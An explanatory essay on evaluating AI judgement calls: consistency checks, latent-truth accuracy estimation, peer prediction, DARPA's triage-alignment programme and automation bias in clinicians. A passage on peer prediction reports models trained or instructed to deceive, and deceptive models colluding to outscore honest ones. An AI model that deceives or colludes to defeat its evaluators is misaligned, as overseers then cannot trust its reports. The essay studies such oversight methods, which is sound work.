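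More often, an extra option changes the strength of a preference. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both originals and measured how much the odds between those two changed. Their index is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.50. The models mostly kept the two original portfolios in the same order, so the extra option mattered mainly when a model had been close to indifferent.

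*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the same problem in Jev, an online model that gives a probability for each option on a list. Extra options typically moved the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival by 22% to 68%, even when they got almost no probability. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option fixed this, but the model then chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often, so improving consistency alone can make a system less accurate.

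The odds between two options can reasonably change when a third is added. *Prism-1* (2026) mentions a standard counterexample in which a traveller is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, it will probably take passengers from the red bus and not from the car, so the odds of the car against the red bus rise from 1:1 to about 2:1. It is harder to defend a system that reverses its ranking of the original two options, unless the new option gives the system information about them.

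### Consistent and wrong

An AI system that ranked the districts alphabetically would be useless to the coordinator, but it would pass these tests. It would put East first, then North, South and West. Shuffling the list would not change this order, its choices would never be circular, and dropping a district would not reorder the rest. The ranking would also pass the dominance check, because West happens to come last.

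*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes this point about a much stricter set of tests. Several theorems in economics show that if someone's choices obey certain rules, some fixed goal would explain them all. A system that passes these tests behaves as if it had such a goal, but the goal could be terrible. Pokharel and colleagues similarly warn that counting circles cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. An AI system that always put one ethnic group last would get a perfect score.

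Failing a consistency check is much more informative than passing one, because a single clear contradiction proves that something is wrong, while a system that passes may still have errors that the evaluator's rules do not cover.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Consistency checks can show that a system makes mistakes, but not how often it is right. If several systems or people have answered the same questions, evaluators can use a latent-truth model to estimate how often each is right from how often their answers match. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients as the example.

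Suppose three face recognition systems each say whether the two photographs in a pair show the same person. Nobody can track down the people to find out. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracy of the first two systems, and a₁₂ the share of pairs on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, and each system is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, then

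a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which rearranges to

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 2a₁₂ − 1

Suppose systems 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, systems 1 and 3 on 66%, and systems 2 and 3 on 62%. Write q for 2p − 1. The three equations are then

q₁q₂ = 0.48, q₁q₃ = 0.32, q₂q₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives q₁² = 0.64, so q₁ is 0.8 and system 1 is right 90% of the time. Then q₂ is 0.6 and q₃ is 0.4, so the other two are right 80% and 70% of the time. We get all three figures without anyone having to identify a face.

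The equations have a second solution, in which the systems are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Agreement alone cannot rule this out, because systems that are usually wrong also tend to agree. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the systems do better than chance.

The accuracies also help in judging individual answers. When system 1 disagrees with the other two, either it is right and they are both wrong (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054), or it is wrong and they are both right (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056). System 1 is therefore right in about 49% of these cases, so a person should look at the photographs.

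Dawid and Skene's model allows a judge to make different kinds of mistakes at different rates. For example, a judge may miss real matches more often than it reports false ones. The fitting method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to the better judges, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

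In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that doctors can estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who is sick, if they use both tests on two groups of patients in which the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are the share of sick patients in each group and how often each test is wrong on sick and on healthy people. The results from each group supply three independent figures, so the two groups together supply as many figures as there are unknowns. This works only if the tests are equally accurate in both groups and, among patients with the same true condition, their mistakes are independent.

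### Shared mistakes

Independence is the weakest assumption when the judges are AI systems. Suppose three systems are each right 70% of the time, but the first two are copies of each other under different names. The copies agree on every pair of photographs, and each agrees with the third system on 58%. Then q₁² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, so the calculation gives an accuracy of 100% for both copies and only 58% for the third system.

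Partial overlap causes the same problem to a lesser degree. If the first two systems are both wrong on 20% of pairs, instead of the 9% expected by chance, they agree on 80%. The calculation then estimates their accuracy at 89% and the third system's at 60%, although all three are still right 70% of the time. Three systems give three agreement figures and three unknown accuracies, which leaves no figure to test the assumption that errors are independent. A fourth system would raise the number of agreement figures to six, which can expose two systems that agree suspiciously often, but not a mistake that all four share.

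Different language models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably show some of this overlap too. But models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, and the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

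When AI judges scored health advice for Rwanda, they agreed with one another more than they agreed with the clinicians, and more than the clinicians agreed among themselves. A latent-truth model would therefore tend to treat the AI judges as more accurate. They may have been, but they may also have agreed because most of them gave longer replies higher scores, in which case relying on the model could mislead a hospital.

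An evaluator can reduce the problem by including judges who are likely to make different mistakes, such as people, or software that works differently. Checking a small random sample of questions against the facts also helps. If someone confirms the identities in 100 pairs of photographs and the two copies are right on about 70, their 100% rating is clearly too high.

### Peer prediction

Latent-truth models take the answers as given, but people and AI systems may have reasons not to answer honestly. Peer prediction methods reward an answer for how well it helps predict what others report. An early one is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys on subjective questions. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

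Suppose a relief agency asks 100 drivers whether they have ever crossed a flooded road against orders, and 30 say yes. People tend to think that others are like them, so the drivers who say yes predict that 40% will do so, while those who say no predict 15%. The method uses the geometric mean of the predictions, which is about 20% for yes and 77% for no. The score for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

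yes: ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.4

no: ln(0.70 / 0.77) ≈ −0.1

Each driver expects to score best by answering honestly, provided that the others are honest too. A driver whose honest answer is no expects only 15% of the others to say yes, which would give "yes" a score of about −0.15 and "no" about 0.05. Drivers who have crossed a flooded road expect "yes" to score better. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

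Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, the predictor, estimates how likely one of them was to give the answer it gave. The predictor then sees a second model's answer and estimates again. The second model's score is

log Pr(first answer | second answer) − log Pr(first answer)

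The test scores a model's answer by how much it helps to predict another model's answer. If it raises the estimated probability of the other model's answer from 10% to 30%, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.7. Every model takes a turn in both roles. The idea is that a better-informed model's answer can help to predict the answers of a less-informed one, including its likely mistakes, but a false or empty answer helps very little.

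The researchers gathered 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the scoring process. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Further training on peer prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on scores from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

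Peer prediction was also better than a weak AI judge at telling honest models from models instructed to deceive. AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues suggest that peer prediction still works at this gap because a strong predictor can work out much of the answer itself, while a weak one depends more on the answer it is given. An honest answer therefore helps a weak predictor more, and a misleading one harms it more.

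The results for single questions were weaker. When the researchers paired honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. Guessing would give 50%. Peer prediction was also a poor substitute for a capable judge. Its scores had a correlation of at most 0.19 with whether an answer was correct, compared with 0.24 for the best AI judge. With the largest predictor, the correlation was negative.

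Under this method, honesty is a good strategy when the others are honest, but models that all tell the same lie can also predict one another's answers very well. In one test with four models, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. The method often worked better in such groups with a much weaker predictor, though the researchers still regard collusion as an unsolved problem. Shared mistakes presumably have a similar effect, because a wrong answer that most models give also helps to predict the others' answers.

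Peer prediction worked best in subjects with a clear chain of reasoning. The correlation between its scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar beliefs in science and mathematics. If so, the method will be least reliable in the subjects where people most need a substitute for an answer key.

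### When there is no hidden truth

Latent-truth models and peer prediction both assume that there is a true answer to recover. It may be a fact about the world, such as whether two photographs show the same person, or a fact about the person answering, such as whether a driver crossed a flooded road. When people disagree about values, these methods still produce numbers, but the numbers no longer measure accuracy.

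Suppose three coordinators use the same forecasts to decide which of two districts should go first in each of 100 invented floods. Two of them want to reach the most people, and they agree in 90 cases. The third wants to protect people who cannot walk, and agrees with each of the others in 60. The equations for the face recognition systems give accuracies of 95%, 95% and 61%, even though the third coordinator has not made more mistakes than the others. If two of the three had instead wanted to protect people who cannot walk, and the agreement figures had been the same, the one who wanted to reach the most people would have scored 61%.

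Peer prediction would also favour the majority, because an answer based on common priorities is a better predictor of what others will say. The Bayesian Truth Serum could encourage the coordinators to report their priorities honestly, which would be useful, but it could not show whose priorities were right.

Before using either method, an evaluator should therefore separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The psychiatrists who scored mental health replies disagreed in both ways, and a latent-truth model fitted to their scores would have treated both as error.

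Consistency checks work for judgement calls because they compare a system's choices with one another, which requires no reference answer. For example, if an AI system ranks the larger district first when the coordinator lists it first, but ranks the district with the hospital first when the list is reversed, it is not following anyone's priorities. A coordinator who prioritises the number of people and one who prioritises people who cannot walk could both pass every check, so somebody has to decide whose priorities the system should follow.

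## Matching the judgement of a chosen person

When people disagree about priorities, one solution is to choose a person whose priorities an AI system should follow, then test whether the system decides as that person would. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to develop this idea. It began with battlefield triage, in which a medic decides which of several wounded people to treat first. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), covers "difficult" decisions, which have no right answer and on which trusted experts often disagree. The programme goes beyond decision support, because DARPA wants algorithms that could eventually make these decisions without a human.

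The approach comes from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where a tumour ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the outlines several radiologists have drawn. If the program's outlines fall within the radiologists' range over many trials, the researchers consider the program comparable to a human expert. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains how this could work for triage. Researchers would give trusted people and an algorithm the same hard choices and compare the patterns in their answers.

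The algorithm can match the judgement of a group or of one person. DARPA gives the example of a senior surgeon who commands a combat hospital. This surgeon would probably have to answer for every decision made there, including an algorithm's, and so has good reason to want an algorithm that reflects their priorities.

### Measuring a medic's priorities

The researchers start by choosing attributes, which are tendencies that lead experts to different decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define four for triage:

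- Merit focus is how much someone considers whether patients are to blame for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how much someone favours patients from their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how much someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is how much someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those they have already found.

Medics then answer scenario questions, called probes, whose options reflect a high or low level of an attribute. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes from an earlier stage of the programme. In one, an ambulance worker is loading a patient after a shooting at a shop. A colleague says that someone inside is just as badly hurt, and that according to the police, the patient in the ambulance is an armed robber who shot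 the clerk inside. The ambulance has room for only one. Taking the robber counts as high "continuing care", a preference for staying with a patient already in treatment. Unloading the robber and taking the clerk counts as low.

An ambulance worker might also unload the robber because the clerk seems more deserving of help, a motive that has little to do with continuity. Researchers cannot separate these motives from a single answer, so they need several scenarios in which the attributes favour different choices. Two medics who both want to save the most lives may also disagree about whether to search or stay because one expects to find more casualties than the other does.

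The answers form the medic's profile. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) represented each attribute as a probability distribution, because someone who usually tries to save the most lives may not do so every time. They estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per scenario. However, they used only about 12 per attribute in one trial and six in the next, and filled the gaps with statistical smoothing.

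### Steering a model and scoring the match

The simplest way to steer a language model towards a profile is to describe the attribute in its instructions. Hu and colleagues asked each model for five answers under instructions to show a high level of an attribute and five under instructions to show a low level. Answers given under the instructions opposite to the target counted against the option they chose. With Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023, the share of choices that matched the target rose from about 50% to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. When steered towards continuing care, the model chose the robber.

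Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method from the company that built this system. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.2 on merit focus and 0.9 on search or stay. Option A scores 0.8 on both, and option B scores 0.3 and 0.4. The straight-line distances from the profile are

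A: √(0.6² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.61

B: √(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.51

The formula picks B. If search or stay counts double, the distances become 0.62 and 0.71, and the formula picks A. A profile therefore determines a choice only once someone decides how much each attribute matters in the situation. Kitware has since added a step that predicts these weights.

*Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper that introduced this method, counts a choice as correct if its labelled attribute values are the closest to the target profile. "Accuracy" in this research therefore means matching the target profile, and a highly accurate system can still give bad medical care.

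An alignment score measures how well a system's choices match a person's. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions P and Q:

JSD = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80% of cases. The divergence is about 0.01 for a system that does so in 70% of cases and 0.28 for one that does so in 20%. But a system that does so in 80% of cases would have a divergence of 0 even if it disagreed with the medic on 40% of them, because the two could choose otherwise in different cases. DARPA's call for proposals therefore requires an algorithm to show the same attributes as the person in the same contexts.

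### The trial with military medical staff

McVay and colleagues tested whether people trust a system more when it matches them. They recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. After answering the probes, participants saw decisions by a system steered towards a profile like their own, a system steered towards a very different profile, and an unsteered baseline.

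Trust rose with alignment. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems were steered on one attribute and 0.23 when steered on several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. But when participants had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

These results are compatible. Some people rate every system high and others rate them all low, which weakens the correlation but does not affect a choice between two systems. A forced choice also counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

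DARPA's preliminary targets were for people to prefer the aligned system to the baseline 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes these figures as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI. That would be a much greater achievement, because a forced choice makes people pick a system even if they would never delegate a decision about a patient to either one. DARPA also wanted a correlation with trust of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. The reported correlations are below both targets, though DARPA specified a slightly different measure.

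Earlier trials had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. They then simplified the scenarios, added a score for the severity of each injury, and ran another trial. This time, alignment on a preference for saving the most lives predicted trust, but alignment on a preference for patients likely to recover a good quality of life did not. When the researchers changed how they calculated the profiles and reanalysed the same data, alignment on either attribute predicted trust. The new method may be better, but they adopted it after seeing the first results. McVay and colleagues' results add useful evidence because they come from different attributes.

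### Virtual reality and cyber defence

A profile based on written questions is of little use if people behave differently in an emergency. McVay and colleagues therefore used virtual reality to test whether profiles predict what people do when they can move around and choose their own actions. They report that the profiles predicted, among other things, the order in which people treated casualties, whom they evacuated and how they responded to threats. They do not give the size of these effects, so the profiles may have predicted behaviour closely or only a little better than chance. Virtual reality is also a weak test of how people weigh their own safety, because they may take risks in a simulation that they would avoid under real fire.

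The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extended the method to cyber defence. The attributes are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping services running). Restoring an infected server from a clean copy removes the attacker but temporarily cuts off the server's users, so competent defenders may disagree about when to do it.

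Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained a program to defend a simulated network and combined it with a second policy that favours a chosen priority:

π = (1 − α)·π(trained) + α·π(aligned)

Each π gives the probability of each possible action. If the trained policy restores a server with probability 0.2, the aligned policy does so with probability 0.9, and α is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.55. Operators can change α during an attack without retraining the program. In another version, the program switches between the two policies depending on the state of the network. The researchers report that this version significantly improved alignment while preserving the program's core performance.

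Cyber defence is easier to check than triage in one respect, because the simulation records which machines the attacker has compromised. But the simulation can't determine how much downtime a hospital should accept to keep its records secret. The researchers left the servers most relevant to the three attributes out of the trained program's reward, so the conflict between performance and alignment partly reflects how they designed the test.

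### Does trust show that a decision is good?

The programme's argument is roughly that a responsible person already has the authority to make these decisions, so they can reasonably delegate to a system that decides as they would. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as willingness to delegate and says the programme focuses on human attributes, whereas AI researchers often base trust on measures such as error rates. But people can be willing to delegate to a system that makes bad decisions.

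In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) showed triage decisions to 263 people with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the system had made the same kind of choice as the participant. Agreement with untrained participants was little evidence of good triage. Military medics know far more, but a medic with a bad habit may also trust a system that shares it.

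DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) sets the goal of AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so". The programme addresses misplaced trust mainly by treating basic competence separately from alignment. For example, Bray (2025) describes a test of Kitware's system on more than 10,000 synthetic casualties, each labelled according to three standard triage protocols. The labels provide a reference standard, so researchers can check whether the system recognises an urgent case before considering whose priorities it follows. However, the three protocols can disagree about the same casualty.

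Whoever delegates to a system still has to weigh its competence against its alignment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation depends on an agent's accuracy and the actions available to it, as well as its values. For a specific kind of task, it can be best to delegate to an agent with noticeably different values. A commander might reasonably prefer a system that searches for new casualties slightly too often over one that shares the commander's exact priorities but misses one internal bleed in five.

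Even an unsteered system gives some errors more or less weight than others, which is a good argument for the programme. If missing an emergency is k times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat a case as an emergency when the probability that it is one exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k at 9, the threshold is 10%. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) inferred such weights by comparing language models' decisions with their own probability estimates in 1,248 versions of triage cases. The default weights varied substantially between models and settings, and clinicians could not easily predict them. When the researchers stated a different priority, all the Claude models moved in the right direction, but generally not far enough. A hospital should therefore measure a system's priorities after steering it, even if the instructions are clear.

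### Loyalty to one's own unit

A medic with a strong affiliation focus might treat a comrade before a more badly injured stranger, and a system that copied this medic faithfully would do the same. For low fairness, Hu and colleagues instructed the model to favour its own group and people of high status, and to let its reasoning "reflect your prejudices".

Steering can also override medical need. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. An unsteered model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. After the researchers steered it to reward moral behaviour, it treated the other person first. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldiers receive treatment first. A military system that passed over the more urgent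 patient because of merit or loyalty would break this rule, however closely its choices matched those of a trusted medic.

Measuring such a preference can still be useful. Medics may favour their own unit without realising it, and the probes can reveal this. A hospital could then remove affiliation from the profile and keep the rest. Staff could check that this had worked by swapping the unit badges of two patients in a test case and seeing whether the order changed. Copying the preference into an algorithm would be worse than leaving it in one medic, because DARPA imagines using such algorithms across the entire force.

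Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation can amplify bias. They give the example of a system that puts severely disabled patients last because its user cares strongly about quality of life after treatment. They respond that a profile should complement official medical doctrine, not override it. A program could do this by applying the profile only to options that the law and the protocol allow.

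This would prevent the worst cases but leave some difficult ones. If two soldiers' cases are equally urgent, the rules may allow either to go first, and a preference for one's own unit could break the tie. Some people would see this as harmless loyalty, but the soldier from the other unit could reasonably ask for a coin toss.

### Patients, commanders and the law

In DARPA's example, the hospital commander's profile is the standard because the commander has the training and authority, and would probably be held responsible. This makes sense for decisions the commander already delegates to junior staff, who are expected to follow the commander's priorities even when their own differ. But a commander's authority has limits. For example, a conscious patient can refuse an amputation even if the commander would choose to amputate.

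When the system has to represent a group, DARPA plans to match it to the largest cluster of experts with similar attributes. DARPA expected the evaluators to supply a pool of only about three to five people, so the largest cluster could be two people. A different pool could also produce a different standard. The pool leaves out patients and the public, although researchers have surveyed both about priorities for donated kidneys.

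DARPA (2023) assigned two organisations to bring in experts on the ethical, legal and social questions. McVay and colleagues also suggest that a similar system could help represent a patient's priorities in medical decisions. A profile of those priorities could help doctors choose between treatments for an unconscious patient, but it would be less useful for deciding whom to treat first, because most patients would presumably choose themselves.

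In one reasonable arrangement, the law and medical protocols rule out some options, each patient's wishes guide their own treatment, and the commander's priorities settle the remaining choices between patients. An alignment score can show whether a system follows this arrangement, but not whether the arrangement is fair.

A profile also records what commanders chose in an exercise, which may differ from what they think they should choose. DARPA envisages a question-and-answer session between the algorithm and the commander before the algorithm is used. The commander could use this session to correct the profile and then approve it as a written policy, which military lawyers and patients' representatives could challenge before anyone is wounded.

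## Human oversight of judgement calls

Even after a commander has approved an AI system's priorities, someone usually has to accept or reject its individual recommendations. Developers and regulators often count on this person, the "human in the loop", to catch mistakes that testing missed. In its guidance on decision support, for example, the FDA expects a doctor to review the basis of each recommendation independently. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when their own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Researchers can plant errors in AI advice to measure how well people resist this bias.

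### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those three cases were about 23 percentage points lower. The advice was optional, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

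Automation bias may not explain all of this gap. The comparison group had good advice, so doctors in the other group would have had less help even if they had spotted and ignored every error.

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by also testing clinicians without AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that the clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right by themselves. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. At these rates, AI advice lowers accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of it comes from the biased model.

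About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's predictions. The explanations for the biased model showed that it had focused on parts of the chest X-ray unrelated to the illness. Jabbour expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the model, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

Experience offers some protection against incorrect AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

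| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Human review caught some of the AI's errors, but not most of them. A hospital that followed every suggestion would have rated all 12 of those mammograms wrongly, while the most experienced radiologists rated just under half of them correctly.

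Working conditions also affect human oversight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, participants shifted their estimates towards the AI's predictions whether or not the system was accurate, and they seemed to shift further under time pressure. Hospitals often buy AI tools to save time, so the people who check the AI's advice may have less time to do it.

A warning attached to an individual recommendation can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from the verdicts of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than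 the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

### When no fact contradicts the advice

All these trials planted errors in questions with known answers. The symptoms or the X-ray contradicted the bad advice, so a careful doctor could catch it. A relief coordinator reviewing an AI system's ranking of districts for evacuation may have no such evidence. The coordinator can check the flood forecast behind the ranking and reject any ranking that puts a dominated district first, but cannot use flood data to determine whether people who cannot walk should go before a larger number who can.

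The coordinator also gets less practice at recognising which kinds of suggestion to distrust. A radiologist can learn this from later biopsy results, but after a flood the coordinator learns which roads closed and never finds out which priority was correct. The traffic lights would not help much either, because on priorities the outputs of three language models can only show whether they match the recommendation, and they may match because the models share a bias.

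Researchers cannot run the same kind of trial on pure judgement calls, because they cannot plant an error in advice that has no right answer. They can still measure how much the advice influences people. Suppose 200 coordinators receive the same forecasts for two districts. Half read that the AI system recommends starting with North, and 80 of these 100 do so. The other half read that it recommends starting with East, and 30 of them start with North. The recommendation changed the share who chose North by 50 percentage points. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the system recommends, half of the coordinators would have followed whichever recommendation they received.

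This isn't necessarily a failure of oversight. If both orders are reasonable, a coordinator may sensibly accept whichever the system offers and get the trucks moving. But then the system has set the priority, and the coordinator's signature isn't evidence that the priority reflects the coordinator's own judgement.

Showing overseers how easily a recommendation changes can help them judge it. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate" for choices between two options when there is no ground truth. Suppose a language model recommends starting with the North district rather than the East. A program repeats the question, then rewords it or swaps the order of the districts. If the answer changes, the recommendation gets the lowest rating, "no warrant". Otherwise, the program adds plausible details, such as a broken lift in East's hospital.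 If one of these changes the answer, the rating is "conditional". If the answer changes only in a related situation, such as a wildfire, the rating is "basic". If it doesn't change in any of these tests, the rating is "strong".

Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on 100 choices across 22 topics. People tended to independently agree on the recommendations with stronger ratings. This held for all seven language models tested and was statistically significant for six.

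As with other consistency checks, a strong rating does not show that a recommendation is right. A "conditional" rating may be more useful, because it can show the coordinator what to find out before deciding. For example, if a broken lift would change the recommendation, someone can phone the hospital to ask whether the lift is working.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simple defence against automation bias is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI system's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared this order with the reverse among 70 American doctors working with a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. One group wrote their own answers, then read the AI system's and revised theirs if they wished. The other group saw the AI system's answers first.

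Doctors who decided first scored 82% after seeing the AI's advice, and those who saw the advice first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher.

These results don't show whether deciding first protects people from bad advice. The AI system scored close to 90% on these cases by itself, so doctors who followed it closely usually benefited. A trial that planted errors in the advice and varied whether doctors decided before or after seeing it would be a better test.

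The trial also found that the AI system often repeated diagnoses it had been shown. Doctors in the group that decided first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the system's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with only 3% of cases when the system answered first. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for an independent second opinion. The obvious remedy is to have the system answer before it receives the doctor's view, and to keep each answer hidden until both are complete.

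For judgement calls, the main benefit of having coordinators decide first may be the record it leaves. If they write down an evacuation order and a reason before they see the system's order, the relief agency can later count how often they changed their minds, and in which direction. A coordinator who switches because the system's output showed a blocked road has learned something, but repeated switches with no reason given may just be deference.

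Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people often gave less weight to advice that was further from their initial judgement. But in one study it cites, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they had strongly disagreed at first, so the effect probably depends on the people and the task.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

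Alternatively, the AI system can recommend nothing. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which can filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones but leaves the choice to the user. The user picks an option to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it. Since the system need not offer a recommendation to accept, the user has to think about the evidence.

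The results so far are mixed. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions with this method than with recommendations, or with explanations alone. They also relied less on the AI system, though they were slightly more likely to reject it when it would have helped. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement. Its participants saw the evidence only if they asked for it, and made little use of it. A design that requires people to read the evidence might work better but would take longer.

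Le and colleagues' system measures "weight of evidence", which is usually the logarithm of how much more likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a high gauge reading is three times as likely when a road is about to flood as when it is not, the reading has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a flood. A reading that is equally likely either way has a weight of 0.

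The calculation only works for a hypothesis that is true or false, such as a flood forecast, and not for a priority. For a judgement call, the system can only list considerations, such as the number of patients who cannot walk, and somebody has to decide which ones belong on the list. A system that lists four reasons for North and one for East has nearly made a recommendation, so an evaluator should test these lists for bias too. The test with 200 coordinators would work if it compared two versions of the list instead of two recommendations.

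### Appeals

In an appeals process, reviewers look at cases in which somebody claims that the rules produced the wrong result, rather than approving every decision. Appeals suit rules that work for most people but cannot cover everyone.

The UK's selection policy for liver transplants (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025) requires all transplant centres to use the same criteria for adding patients to the waiting list, "in the interests of equity and justice", but allows appeals in exceptional cases. A National Appeals Panel has considered these appeals since 2011. Each of the seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre that submits the appeal. The patient joins the list if at least four centres agree. The panel normally decides within five working days, but for the most urgent patients the centres must reply within 12 hours.

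The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020 and approved 128 of them. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of these survived at least five years. Nationally, about 83% of adults survive that long after a first, non-urgent transplant for a standard reason. The panel evidently did not waste livers on patients with little hope. But many of its patients were young, with a median age of 39, and the figures don't cover the people who would otherwise have received those livers. They also don't show whether the 19 adults whose appeals the panel declined would have done badly.

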